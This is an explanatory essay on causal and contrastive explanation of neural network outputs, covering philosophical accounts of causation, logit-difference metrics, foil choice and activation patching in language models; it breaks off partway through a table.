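# Contrastive and Counterfactual Causal Explanation of Neural Network Outputs by Internal Components

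## What it means for an internal state to explain an output

A neural network computes its output in many small steps, each producing numbers that later steps use. Explaining an output causally by internal components means finding which of these numbers, the network's internal states, made a difference to it. In the basic experiment, a researcher runs the network, changes one internal state, lets the remaining steps run as usual, and compares the output with that of an unchanged run. This work is called causal interpretability, and it overlaps heavily with mechanistic interpretability, the wider effort to reverse-engineer how networks produce their outputs. In *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) date the first signs of causal interpretability to 2017 and 2018, when researchers began forcing individual neurons on or off. They credit its wider spread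 to a method that Vig and colleagues published in 2020 for scoring neurons and attention heads by causal importance. Its idea of causation is older and comes from philosophy.

Subject-verb agreement is a convenient example. A language model given the words "The key" should rate "is" above "are" as the next word, and the order should flip if it is given "The keys" instead. Some chain of internal states connects whether the noun is singular or plural to the model's choice of verb. If somebody claims that one state in that chain is why the model wrote "is", what has to be true for the claim to be correct?

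### The network as a causal model

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) defines a causal model as a set of variables, each with a range of possible values, and a set of mechanisms, one per variable. Each mechanism computes its variable's value from the values of other variables, called the variable's parents. If the dependencies contain no loops, the model has exactly one solution, found by running the computation forward. An intervention changes a mechanism. A hard intervention replaces the mechanism with a constant, so that the variable keeps the chosen value whatever its parents' values, while every other mechanism works as before.

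A neural network already has this form. Its inputs, internal values and outputs are the variables, and the trained weights fix the function that sets each one. Geiger and colleagues write out a toy network with four inputs, two layers of four hidden units and one output. Two units in its first hidden layer compute

$$h_1 = \max(0,\, x_1 - x_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\, x_2 - x_1).$$

Both $h_1$ and $h_2$ are zero exactly when $x_1$ and $x_2$ are equal. The inputs $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$ give $h_1 = 1$ and $h_2 = 0$. If an experimenter then sets $h_1$ to 0 without changing the inputs, the later layers compute as if the inputs were equal.

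A transformer, the architecture of nearly all current language models, is a much larger object of the same sort. It splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each token position. This running vector is the residual stream. The text passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to the stream in two ways:

- **Attention heads** move information between positions. As Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, describe the mechanism, a head computes a "query", a "key" and a "value" vector for each token, scores each pair of tokens by the dot product of one token's query with the other's key, and normalises the scores into weights. Its output at a position is the sum of the value vectors under those weights.
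- **MLP neurons** (MLP stands for multi-layer perceptron) work on one position at a time. Each takes a weighted sum of the numbers there and passes it through a non-linear function.

After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into logits, one raw score for each token in its vocabulary, and then converts the logits into probabilities for the next token. In "The key", the final position is the noun itself, so the noun's grammatical number can be in the residual stream there from the start. In "The key to the cabinets", an attention head has to bring the number of "key" forward from an earlier position.

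A component is any part of the network that an experimenter can intervene on, such as a neuron, an attention head, a layer's output, or a direction. An activation is the value a component takes when the network processes a given input. A direction is a weighted combination of neurons' activations, and it need not line up with any single neuron. A sparse feature is one of a large learned dictionary of directions, only a few of which are active on any given input. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers confusingly use the word "feature" both for something inside the network and for the property of the input that it represents. A sparse feature is something inside the network, and it may or may not represent a property of the input, such as plural number.

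### Lewis and Woodward on making a difference

David Lewis gave the best-known counterfactual account of causation in 1973. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) explains that an event $e$ causally depends on a distinct event $c$ if $e$ would occur were $c$ to occur, and would not occur were $c$ not to occur. If both events happened, only the second condition needs checking. An event causes $e$ if a chain of such dependences leads from it to $e$. The word "distinct" excludes cases where one event is part of the other. For example, you would not have written "Larry" had you not written "rr", but writing "rr" did not cause you to write "Larry". Likewise, a layer's output vector would have been different without a particular neuron's value, but that value is part of the vector, not a cause of it.

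Lewis also restricted which counterfactuals count. To work out what would have happened without an event $c$, he held the past fixed up to the moment of $c$, supposed a small local violation of the laws that removes $c$, and let the rest unfold lawfully. This rules out backtracking, which is reasoning from the absence of $c$ to the absence of its cause. Suppose that one event causes both $c$ and $e$, and that neither effect acts on the other. Lewis's rule blocks the argument that without $c$ the common cause would not have happened, and so $e$ would not have happened either. Philosophers have argued at length about how to carry out this thought experiment for events in the world, but it is a routine operation in a network, because a hard intervention leaves everything upstream unchanged, overrides one mechanism and lets the others run.

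James Woodward's interventionist account centres on that operation. As Millière and Buckner state it, $X$ is a direct cause of $Y$ if and only if some possible intervention on $X$ would change $Y$, or the probabilities of $Y$'s values, while all other variables stay fixed. Explaining something then means finding what makes a difference to it, which makes it possible to answer what Geiger and colleagues, who adopt the account, call "what-if-things-were-different" questions. Older theories in this family defined causes by what a free human action could bring about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* argues that free action is inadequate for this purpose and turns to the more neutral notion of intervention.

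Woodward's version is more practical for work on networks because it uses variables and their values, while Lewis's uses events that happen or fail to happen. An activation always has some value, and an experimenter can change it. The clause about holding all other variables fixed defines a *direct* cause, but many experiments on networks let everything after the altered state respond. They therefore measure the state's direct influence together with its influence through later components.

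### Reading a state and using it

Before interventions became common, researchers mostly studied internal states with probes. A probe is a separate classifier trained to predict a property of the input from the network's activations. If a probe can tell singular from plural subjects with high accuracy, the activations carry information about grammatical number, but the network may not use it.

A two-neuron example shows why. Suppose that two neurons both take the value $+1$ on "The key" and $-1$ on "The keys", and that the later layers amount to

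$$\text{score of "is"} - \text{score of "are"} = 3h_1 + 0h_2.$$

A probe on $h_2$ identifies the subject's number every time. But if we run "The key" and set $h_2$ to $-1$, the difference stays at 3 and the model still ranks "is" above "are". If we set $h_1$ to $-1$ instead, the difference drops to $-3$ and the model ranks "are" above "is". Observation alone could not have distinguished the two neurons, because they agree on every input. Both are effects of a common cause. Inferring from the probe's success that $h_2$ affects the verb relies on backtracking, which here means reasoning that if $h_2$ had been different, the noun would have been different, and so the verb would have been too.

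Millière and Buckner compare decoding information from a network's activations to throwing block letters into a pond and reading the word from the ripples. A good enough instrument might recover the word, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents it. Millière and Buckner take from Harding (2023) three conditions for saying that an activation pattern represents a feature of the input: the pattern carries information about the feature, it influences behaviour in a way relevant to the task, and it can misrepresent the feature. Standard probes test only the first condition. Similarly, a high attention weight on a word shows where a head's output comes from, but not whether anything later in the network depends on that output. Researchers have found many heads that they can switch off with little visible effect on performance.

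Probing still helps narrow the search. If no classifier can recover number from a state, that state is unlikely to be what passes number on to the verb. But Mueller and colleagues note that claims in probing studies were often not verified causally, and they think this probably pushed the field towards interventions. In an early combination of the two methods, Giulianelli and colleagues (2018) trained a probe and then used its gradients to alter the activations.

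### This rather than that

Even after an intervention, the claim "this state caused that output" is incomplete unless it specifies the alternatives to the state and the output. The philosopher Jonathan Schaffer illustrates this in *Causal Contextualism* with a train switch that has three settings. "Broken" derails the train, "local" brings it slowly to the station, and "express" brings it there quickly. Suppose somebody sets the switch to local and the passengers arrive. The setting caused them to arrive if the alternative was broken, but not if it was express, because they would have arrived either way. Setting the switch to local rather than express did, however, cause them to arrive slowly rather than quickly.

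Schaffer concludes that a causal claim has four places:

$$c \text{ rather than } c^{*} \text{ causes } e \text{ rather than } e^{*}.$$

His rough test is that the claim holds if $e^{*}$ would have occurred had $c^{*}$ occurred. This is stricter than Lewis's condition, because the specific alternative $e^{*}$ must replace $e$, and it isn't enough for $e$ to be absent when $c$ is.

The full claim about the verb is that the component's having its value on "The key", rather than its value on "The keys", caused the model to prefer "is" rather than "are". Suppose that the component encodes only the subject's number, and that the verb depends on it. Then the claim is true, because substituting the plural value makes the model prefer "are". Substituting the value from "The lock" leaves the preference for "is" unchanged, so the difference between the key and lock values doesn't explain the verb.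 Nor does the component explain why the model wrote "is" rather than "was", because changing the number doesn't change the tense. A researcher might also set the component to zero and find that the model now prefers a third word, perhaps "of". That would show that "is" depended on the component in Lewis's sense, but not that the component explains why the model chose "is" over "are".

Weber and De Bal (2015), in *Contrastive Causation in Genetics and in Physics*, find the same pattern in the coat colour of guinea pigs. Animals with genotype BB or Bb are black, and those with bb are white. Having BB rather than bb is a cause of a black animal's colour, but having BB rather than Bb is not, so "BB caused the black coat" has no definite truth value until we specify the alternative. For a white animal, both alternatives to bb would have produced a black coat, so "bb caused the white coat" is clear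 without specifying one. Networks are like the black guinea pig because many different internal states lead to the output "is".

Most philosophers have held that causation relates two things, a cause and an effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2003) calls this the standard view and says that people assume it far more often than they defend it. It also lists three-place views, which add a contrast to either the cause or the effect but not both. Defenders of the two-place view, including Lewis, say that all the factors are causes and that causal verdicts shift because context determines which are worth mentioning. Schaffer replies that speakers deny the rejected claims outright rather than treating them as true but irrelevant, as when a forest ranger says that lightning, not oxygen, caused the fire.

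That seems a good argument about the word "cause", but experiments can proceed before the dispute is settled. An intervention must replace the actual value with a specific alternative, and someone must decide which change in the output counts. The experiment therefore includes both contrasts, even if the write-up doesn't mention them.

A causal claim can be ill-defined when the alternative is a class of values. *Causation and contrast classes*, a paper in *Philosophical Studies*, treats both contrasts as sets and finds causation well defined only in uniform cases, where either all of the alternative causes relate in the right way to the alternative effects or none do. Suppose a researcher takes replacement values from twenty plural nouns and twelve of them flip the verb. On this view, the claim about "a plural value" in general has no single answer, and the researcher has to report the mixed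 result or choose a narrower class.

### Full access is not yet an explanation

Neural networks are unusually well suited to counterfactual experiments. An experimenter can read any activation, set it to any number and rerun the same input with nothing else changed. The comparison between the two runs is exact, apart from rounding, because the weights and the input together determine the logits. Chance enters only if the model then samples a word from its probabilities. A biologist cannot run one animal twice from the same moment, with and without a drug, and so has to compare groups. Geiger and colleagues imagine a science of the mind with unlimited power to record and alter neural activity, and observe that people who study artificial networks already have this power, within the limits of their computing budget.

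Millière and Buckner also ask what work would remain for someone with that power, and they agree with many earlier authors that a great deal would. One could write down a language model completely as a single enormous composite function. This description would be true and would predict every output, but they consider it useless for explaining what the model does in a particular context. They call the habit of settling such questions by appeal to next-token prediction or matrix multiplication the "re-description fallacy".

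Exhaustive experiments do not fill the gap either, because $n$ neurons have $2^n$ subsets. One layer output in the smallest version of GPT-2, a model from 2019, has 768 numbers and therefore more than $10^{231}$ subsets. These subsets also leave out every direction that combines neurons in unequal proportions. Williams and colleagues doubt that any one way of dividing a network into parts is the correct one. They judge a division by how well it supports understanding, prediction and control for the purpose at hand, and they require its parts to have a demonstrated role in producing the behaviour.

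Under Woodward's definition, a full list of the causes of "is" would include nearly everything in the network, because almost any change to an activation shifts the logits slightly. Most of those shifts would leave "is" ahead of "are". Which causes matter depends on two choices that the weights do not determine: which output difference to explain, and which alternative values to consider for each state.

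## The output and its alternative

Philosophers debated which alternatives an explanation addresses long before anyone asked this about neural networks. In 1980 Bas van Fraassen proposed that "Why P?" is short for "Why P, in contrast to the other members of X?" Here P is the topic and X is the contrast class, the set of alternatives the question considers. According to Miller's *Contrastive Explanation* (2018), a person who asks this question presupposes that P is true and that the other members of X are false. The answer must be true and relevant to the topic, but what counts as relevant varies. In van Fraassen's *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation* (1980), for example, a guest complains about a tower's long shadow, and his host explains it with family history instead of optics.

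The requirement that an explanation of a network's output name an internal state determines what is relevant, but it doesn't determine the contrast class. If the fact to be explained is the output "is", the alternative, called the foil, might be "are", "was" or the rest of the vocabulary.

### Lipton's condition and Miller's formal version

Under Peter Lipton's Difference Condition (1990), explaining why P rather than Q requires citing a cause of P and the absence of a corresponding event from the history of not-Q. Miller illustrates this with a program that labels a picture "crow". The lack of white patches explains why the program chose "crow" instead of "magpie". The beak and feathers also helped cause the label, but they don't explain that choice because magpies have them too.

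David Lewis had suggested a similar approach, in which the explanation cites an event in the history of P that would not have been in the history of Q, had Q occurred. His version compares the actual history with an imagined one, while Lipton's uses only what did and didn't happen. In a network, only the imagined history is hard to specify, because many internal states lead to the same word.

Miller turned Lipton's condition into a definition for structural causal models, the kind of model with variables and mechanisms that a network already is. The definition starts from Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's notion of an actual cause, which is roughly a minimal set of variable values such that the event would not have happened had those values been different. Miller's contrastive cause is a pair of sets of values, and it has to satisfy five conditions:

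1. The actual values are at least part of an actual cause of the fact.
2. The foil is false in the actual situation.
3. In some hypothetical situation that the model allows, the alternative values are at least part of a cause of the foil.
4. The actual and alternative values have nothing in common.
5. No larger pair satisfies the other conditions.

Suppose a classifier labels a picture "bee" rather than "fly". In Miller's table, both insects have six legs and five eyes, but a bee has a stinger and four wings, while a fly has no stinger and two wings. The contrastive cause pairs "stinger, four wings" with "no stinger, two wings". Having six legs is an actual cause of the label "bee", but the fourth condition excludes it from the contrastive cause because flies also have six legs. The definition has the same four places as Schaffer's causal claim, two for values and two for outcomes.

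Miller also distinguishes counterfactual from bi-factual questions. A counterfactual question has the form "Why P rather than Q?" and concerns a single situation in which Q didn't happen. A bi-factual question has the form "Why P but Q?" and concerns two situations that both occurred, as when intensive-care clinicians want to see past patients with similar complaints and different diagnoses. For the verb, the counterfactual question is why the model ranked "is" above "are" after "The key". The bi-factual question is why it ranked "is" higher after "The key" but "are" higher after "The keys". The bi-factual question is easier to answer because both runs exist, so there is no need to search for a hypothetical one. Many experiments on networks use the bi-factual comparison to help answer the counterfactual question. In this example, they would take the alternative internal state from the run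 on "The keys".

### Why a difference of logits

A language model converts its logits $z_1, z_2, \dots$ into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

If we add a constant $c$ to every logit, the numerator and the denominator both gain a factor $e^{c}$, which cancels, and every probability stays the same. A single logit therefore has no fixed zero. To learn that a head added 2 to the logit of "is" tells us nothing about whether the head favoured "is", because it may have added 2 to every other token as well. A difference between two logits doesn't have this problem:

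$$z_P - z_Q = \log \frac{p_P}{p_Q}.$$

The difference does not depend on the constant or on the scores of any other tokens. It is positive exactly when the model gives a higher score to the fact P than to the foil Q, so it is the natural numerical counterpart of "P rather than Q".

It also splits into contributions from components. As Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023) explain in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, the last state of the residual stream is a sum of what the components wrote into it, and the model computes the logit of token $w$ as the dot product of that sum with a vector $U_w$. If component $k$ wrote the vector $c_k$, then

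$$z_P - z_Q = \sum_k c_k \cdot (U_P - U_Q).$$

Before this step, most transformers also rescale the final vector by a factor that depends on the whole vector, so the split is exact only if we hold that factor at its actual value.

Suppose two heads add these amounts to three logits, and that nothing else in the network favours any of the three words:

| | "is" | "are" | "was" | "is" minus "are" | "is" minus "was" |
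|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Head B | 1 | −1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Head B contributes the entire logit difference between "is" and the foil "are", and head A contributes nothing, while the reverse is true when the foil is "was". These results are consistent with head A promoting present-tense verbs and head B promoting singular ones. Someone who looked only at the logit of "is" would rank A above B, and would name the wrong head if the question was about grammatical number.

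### From classifiers to language models

Contrastive methods for modern language-processing networks first dealt with classifiers, which have few possible outputs. Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability*, took the last hidden vector $h$ of a text classifier and the difference $u = w_P - w_Q$ between the weight vectors of the fact and the foil. They projected $h$ onto $u$, which keeps only what the final layer uses to tell the two classes apart. To score a feature of the input, they removed it, either by masking words or by deleting the linear directions that encode it in $h$, and measured

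$$\delta = \frac{p_P}{p_P + p_Q} - \frac{q_P}{q_P + q_Q},$$

where $p$ and $q$ are the probabilities before and after. Each fraction is the logit difference passed through an S-shaped curve. As the projection leaves $u \cdot h$ unchanged, it cannot alter $\delta$, and the restriction to two classes does the contrastive work.

In one experiment, a RoBERTa model classified whether one sentence entails a second, contradicts it or is neutral towards it. Earlier studies had found that such models tend to predict entailment when the second sentence reuses the words of the first. Jacovi and colleagues found that this overlap affected the choice of entailment rather than neutral ($\delta$ = 0.433) but barely affected the choice of entailment rather than contradiction (0.006). In another experiment, a model predicted people's professions from short biographies. Removing gender information had by far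 its largest effect on the choice of "paralegal" rather than "attorney" (0.804). The two jobs are similar, but 9% of paralegals in the data were male, compared with 62% of attorneys. The next largest effect was 0.225, for professor and teacher. As Jacovi and colleagues acknowledge, the method edits the last layer and removes only linear information, so a score near zero doesn't rule out that earlier layers used the feature.

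A language model selects each token from tens of thousands, and each selection determines grammar, tense and topic together. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) uses the prompt "Can you stop the dog from", which GPT-2 continues with "barking". Ordinary saliency methods, which score how much each input word influences the output, tend to highlight the word just before the prediction, which explains the "-ing" form but not the choice of verb. Yin and Neubig replaced the score of "barking" with its score minus that of an alternative token, called a foil. This highlighted "dog" when the foil was "crying" and "stop" when the foil was "walking".

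They tested three saliency methods, in plain and contrastive form, on 12 sets of sentence pairs that differ in one grammatical point, such as subject-verb agreement. For each pair, they used rules to pick out the word that determines the correct form, then checked how high each explanation ranked it. The contrastive versions generally did slightly better. On a scale where 1 means the word always came first, contrastive erasure scored 0.65 on GPT-2 against 0.61 for plain erasure, and 0.71 against 0.64 on GPT-Neo. Random rankings scored 0.58 on GPT-2 and 0.59 on GPT-Neo. When GPT-2 preferred the ungrammatical form, the contrastive versions had no clear advantage. This is only weak evidence against them, because a method scores well by finding the word the model *should* have used, and the model may have relied on something else when it made a mistake.

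Yin and Neubig also asked ten graduate students to predict which of two words GPT-2 would favour. The students were right 61.4% of the time with no explanation, 64.0% with the plain version of one method and 65.6% with its contrastive version. With erasure, they were right 63.1% of the time using the plain version and 64.6% using the contrastive one. These gains are statistically significant but small. Even contrastive explanations brought accuracy only to 52% on items where the model was wrong, which is close to guessing.

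Both studies trace the output to features of the input. Ferrando and colleagues applied the contrast inside the network, using the sum given above. For each layer of several small language models, they computed how much each word's internal representation contributed to the logit difference between, for example, "has" and "have", then traced those contributions back to the input. Their scores matched the grammatical evidence better than those from the gradient and erasure methods. They also found that MLPs help the model predict grammatically acceptable words.

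Contributions of this kind are calculated from one run, without any intervention. They count only what a component writes directly into the final sum, not its effects on later components. A component may also make the same contribution whatever the prompt. Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, traced credit backwards through GPT-2 on prompts such as "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Alice". Components in the first layer received high credit on every prompt. On matched prompts without the task, they were credited about as often, while components in the next several layers that earlier interventions had tied to the task were credited 30 to 70 percentage points less often. It takes this second run to show that the first-layer components resemble the oxygen in the forest-fire example, a cause that, as Lipton notes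 in *Making a Difference*, doesn't normally explain the fire.

### Probability and KL divergence as rival measures

Instead of a logit difference, a researcher can track the probability of the fact, or the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the output distributions before and after an intervention:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

KL divergence is zero if the distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. We can compare the measures on the same two heads by removing each head's contribution in turn, assuming that "is", "are" and "was" are the whole vocabulary.

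| | "is" minus "are" | "is" minus "was" | Probability of "is" | KL from the intact model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both heads | 2 | 2 | 0.79 | 0 |
| Without A | 2 | 0 | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| Without B | 0 | 2 | 0.47 | 0.31 |

By probability and by KL divergence, the heads are equally important. Both statements are correct, but neither measure can tell us which head chose the singular. The reason is visible in the formula for log probability. For small changes $\Delta z$ in the logits,

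$$\Delta \log p_P \approx \sum_j p_j \,(\Delta z_P - \Delta z_j).$$

The change in log probability is an average of changes in logit differences over the whole vocabulary, weighted by each token's probability. So a researcher who tracks the probability of "is" is still using a foil, which is the entire vocabulary, with the most probable rivals counting most. Chen and colleagues also name no specific foil, and subtract the unweighted average logit over the vocabulary from the target's logit. This also removes the arbitrary constant, but it gives a token that the model would never produce as much weight as the closest competitor.

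Probability also flattens out near 0 and 1. With only two possible words, lowering the logit difference from 8 to 3 reduces the probability of the fact from 0.9997 to 0.95, while an equal drop from 1 to −4 reduces it from 0.73 to 0.02. If two components have equal effects on the logits, the one tested on the more confident prediction will therefore look less important. Jacovi and colleagues' $\delta$ has the same problem. When they masked names and pronouns in biographies that the model had labelled "paralegal", the effect was 10.5% against "attorney" and 0.02% against "composer". Part of that gap may be due to the model giving "composer" very little probability with or without the mask.

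The logit difference can change a lot without changing what the model writes. It can also stay the same when the model's answer changes completely. If an intervention subtracts 5 from the logits of both "is" and "are", their difference is unchanged, but the model may now write "of". Nor does a negative difference mean that the model would have written the foil, because a third token may have a higher logit than both. It is sensible to report the two words' combined probability alongside the difference.

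KL divergence would register the switch to "of". But it has no sign, so it doesn't separate components that support the fact from those that oppose it, and it includes changes that are irrelevant to the question. When Jacovi and colleagues applied their projection without removing any feature, which preserves the fact–foil contrast exactly, the symmetrised KL divergence still averaged 2.195 for "attorney" against "paralegal". All of it came from probability moving between those two professions and the other 25. KL divergence is a good measure for finding everything that keeps the output distribution as it is, but the logit difference is better for a question with a definite foil.

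### Is the foil arbitrary?

If changing the foil changes which head is responsible, a researcher can seemingly make any component the explanation by picking a suitable foil. *Contrastive Projection* (Tuomi, 2026), which reads the difference between a model's internal states on two matched prompts, acknowledges that what the contrast brings out is "chosen, not discovered".

One way to avoid the problem would be to do without contrasts. Temple's *The Contrast Theory of Why-Questions* (1988) argues that contrastive and plain readings of why-questions are equivalent when properly understood, so that "Why P rather than Q?" is an ordinary question about the conjunction "P and not Q". Lipton replied that explaining a conjunction means explaining both halves, which takes far more than the contrastive question requires. In Miller's example, someone who knows only that the insect has four wings can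 say why the program chose "bee" rather than "fly", without knowing everything that led to "bee" or ruled out "fly". The two heads support Lipton's reply. An account of why "is" beat "are" can leave out head A, which raised both, but a full account of why "is" scored high and "are" did not win would have to mention it.

I think the better answer to the charge of arbitrariness is that the foil specifies the question being asked. Head B explains the choice of number and head A explains the choice of tense. These claims appear to conflict only if a writer omits the foil and says that head B "causes the model to say 'is'". Even when no foil is stated, the explanation still has an implicit one. Jacovi and colleagues examined their sentence-pair classifier's mistakes and found that the explanation without a stated foil usually matched one of the contrastive explanations, most often the one whose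 foil was the correct label.

This reply supports each answer, but it doesn't show that every question is worth asking. A researcher who tries fifty foils and reports the one with the most striking component has given a true answer to an uninteresting question. Choosing the foil before looking at the components prevents this. Principled choices include the correct answer when the model was wrong, the runner-up token, and the other half of a grammatical pair.

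Some foils are also interchangeable. Yin and Neubig grouped 10,000 foils by which input words separated them from a given target. With "he" as the target, the feminine pronouns fell into one group, so an explanation against "she" probably holds against "her" too. Other foils have no good explanation because sometimes nothing in the prompt separates them from the target. In the student experiment, accuracy was lowest for pairs such as "fast" and "super" or "son" and "brother", and most errors came on sentences where no input word favoured either option.

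### Outputs with no natural foil

Unlike a verb, a four-paragraph answer to a medical question has no obvious alternative. If the model advised the user to see a doctor, the foil might be an answer that gives no such advice, one that suggests a pharmacist, or one that gives the same advice in a different tone.

The simplest approach is to write out one alternative answer and compare the two at the first token where they part. That brings back an ordinary logit difference, but the first divergence may be a trivial matter of wording, such as "You" against "It". Comparing the complete answers $a$ and $b$ to a prompt $x$ avoids this:

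$$\log \frac{P(a \mid x)}{P(b \mid x)} = \sum_t \log p(a_t \mid x, a_{<t}) - \sum_t \log p(b_t \mid x, b_{<t}).$$

Here $a_{<t}$ is the part of the answer before token $t$. If both answers start with the same tokens, the terms for those tokens cancel. Once the answers diverge, the model is predicting from two different texts, and the arbitrary constant in the logits may differ between them, so the sums must use log probabilities rather than raw logits. The sums also penalise longer answers, since each additional token lowers an answer's probability, and they depend heavily on phrasing that the question was not meant to cover.

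The alternative is to compare kinds of answer. Let $\mathcal{A}$ be all answers that recommend a doctor and $\mathcal{B}$ all those that don't, and use $\log P(\mathcal{A}) - \log P(\mathcal{B})$. If each set contains a single token, this is the logit difference again. Nobody can list every possible answer, so in practice a researcher has to sample many, have a person or another model sort them, and repeat this after each intervention. The sorting rule is then part of the question, so a component may look decisive under one definition of "recommends a doctor" and irrelevant under another. A broad class can also mix different effects. An intervention might remove the advice from some answers and turn others into nonsense, and both would belong to $\mathcal{B}$. A rise in $P(\mathcal{B})$ is therefore not evidence that the component governs the advice, unless the researcher puts nonsense in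 a separate class.

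## Swapping in an internal state from a contrasting input

Choosing a foil determines which difference in the output needs explaining. The internal state also needs an alternative, which is harder to specify because an activation is a list of numbers, and nobody could write out by hand the list that later layers would process as "plural". The network produces such a list whenever it processes a plural noun, so a researcher can run it on "The keys", copy a component's activation, and substitute it for that component's activation in the run on "The key".

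Researchers call this activation patching. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists other names for it, including interchange intervention, causal tracing and causal mediation analysis.

### The three runs

The base input is the one whose run the researcher alters, and the source input supplies the replacement activation. The experiment then has three steps:

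1. Run the network on the source input and save its activations.
2. Run it on the base input and record the output measure, such as the logit difference.
3. Run it on the base input again, but overwrite one component's activation with the value saved from the source run. Let all later steps respond as usual, and record the output measure again.

Any change between steps 2 and 3 is due to the overwritten activation, because nothing else differs. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) presents a browser tool that lets non-experts make this swap by dragging a state from one prompt onto another. In the paper's example, the model completes the base input "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome". Swapping in the layer-20 state at the word "Tower" from a prompt about the Eiffel Tower changes the completion to "Paris".

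A full study repeats step 3 for every component of interest. The smallest GPT-2 has 144 attention heads, so testing them separately takes 144 patched runs per pair of inputs. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest starting with large pieces, such as the whole residual stream at one layer and position, then moving to single heads or neurons once the search has narrowed.

Some of these large patches have a guaranteed result. "The key" and "The keys" differ only in their last word, so copying the whole residual stream at that word, at any layer, reproduces the source output exactly. With "The key to the cabinets" and "The keys to the cabinets", the result depends on the layer. Patching the noun's position has the full effect in the earliest layers and none in the last layers, while the reverse is true of the final position. Attention heads carry the noun's number forward in the layers where the effect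 moves from one position to the other, so those heads are the natural ones to test next.

### Total, direct and indirect effects

The vocabulary of patching comes from causal mediation analysis, which medical and social scientists use to separate the routes through which a cause acts. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, repeat an example from Judea Pearl. A drug gives some patients headaches, those patients take aspirin, and the aspirin affects the disease the drug is meant to treat. The drug has an indirect effect on the disease through the aspirin and a direct effect through everything else.

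In a network, the change of input plays the part of the drug and the component plays the part of the aspirin. Let $Z(b)$ and $Z(s)$ be the component's activations on the base and source inputs, and let $Y(x, z)$ be the output measure when the network runs on input $x$ with the component forced to $z$. Then

$$\text{total effect} = Y(s, Z(s)) - Y(b, Z(b)),$$

$$\text{direct effect} = Y(s, Z(b)) - Y(b, Z(b)),$$

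$$\text{indirect effect} = Y(b, Z(s)) - Y(b, Z(b)).$$

For the total effect, we compare two ordinary runs. For the direct effect, we change the input but hold the component at its base value. For the indirect effect, we keep the base input and give only the component its source value, which is what patching does. Mueller and colleagues use "indirect effect" more broadly, for any replacement value, even one that doesn't come from another input.

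In a non-linear network, the direct and indirect effects need not add up to the total effect. Subtracting the direct effect from the total leaves $Y(s, Z(s)) - Y(s, Z(b))$, the effect of changing the component's state when the input is the source. The indirect effect is the effect of the same change when the input is the base. The two are equal only if the component's influence doesn't depend on the state of the rest of the network.

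A small formula makes the gap visible. Let $z$ stand for the component and $u$ for all other routes from input to output, with both equal to 0 on the base input and 1 on the source input, and suppose that

$$Y = \alpha u + \beta z + \gamma u z.$$

The total effect is $\alpha + \beta + \gamma$, the direct effect is $\alpha$ and the indirect effect is $\beta$, so neither the direct nor the indirect effect includes the interaction $\gamma$. If $\alpha = \beta = 0$ and $\gamma = 1$, the total effect is 1 while the direct and indirect effects are both zero. If $\alpha = \beta = 1$ and $\gamma = -1$, the total effect is again 1, but the direct and indirect effects add up to 2.

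### The recovered fraction

An indirect effect of 3 logits is large if the two inputs differ by 5 and small if they differ by 50. Researchers therefore usually divide by the total effect:

$$R = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{base}}{\text{source} - \text{base}}.$$

In one example, the base is "The keys", the source is "The key", and the metric is the logit of "is" minus the logit of "are". If the base value is −2, the source value is 3 and the patched value is 1, then $R = (1 + 2)/(3 + 2) = 0.6$, so the patch moves the model 60% of the way from its plural to its singular behaviour. Because the patched value is above zero, the model now ranks "is" above "are". A patch with $R = 0.3$ would give a patched value of −0.5 and leave "are" ranked above "is", so a researcher who counted only flipped answers would miss its effect.

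Because of the interaction term, the values of $R$ for different components need not sum to 1, so 0.6 can't be read as one component's share of the effect, with 0.4 left for the others. In the first case above, $R$ is 0 for each route, and in the second it is 1 for each. $R$ can also exceed 1, or fall below 0 if the component works against the source's answer.

Heimersheim and Nanda also point out that a patch can raise the logit difference just by damaging the model. On the base input, the model usually prefers the word whose logit is subtracted, here "are", so a patch that leaves it with no preference between the two words raises the difference. In the numerical example, the difference would rise from −2 to 0, giving $R = 0.4$ for a component that may carry no information about grammatical number. Checking each word's probability separately can help detect this. If "are" has become less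 probable but "is" has not become more probable, damage is a likely explanation.

### The pair of inputs sets the question

If a component has the same activation on both inputs, then $Z(s) = Z(b)$ and the patch changes nothing, even though the component may still be essential. A swap can reveal only the variables on which the two inputs differ.

Heimersheim and Nanda show how the choice of contrasting input controls which components patching finds. Suppose we want to know how a model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Patching from "The Louvre is in" finds components that process the landmark's identity. Patching from an Italian version of the sentence finds components that process the language, and may miss those that recall the fact. If one prompt asks for the Colosseum's city and the other for its country, patching finds components that select which attribute of the landmark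 to report. None of these pairs would find a component that detects only that the sentence is a statement about a place, because both prompts in each pair are statements about a place.

Changing too much causes the opposite problem. Suppose that one component carries the subject's number and another carries the noun's identity, and that the model leans slightly towards "is" after "key" and slightly towards "are" after "lock", whatever the number:

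$$\text{logit of "is"} - \text{logit of "are"} = 2.5\,n + i,$$

where $n$ is +1 for singular and −1 for plural, and $i$ is +0.5 for "key" and −0.5 for "lock". The table gives the recovered fraction for each component, with "The key" as the source.

| Base input | Base value | Source value | $R$, number component | $R$, identity component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
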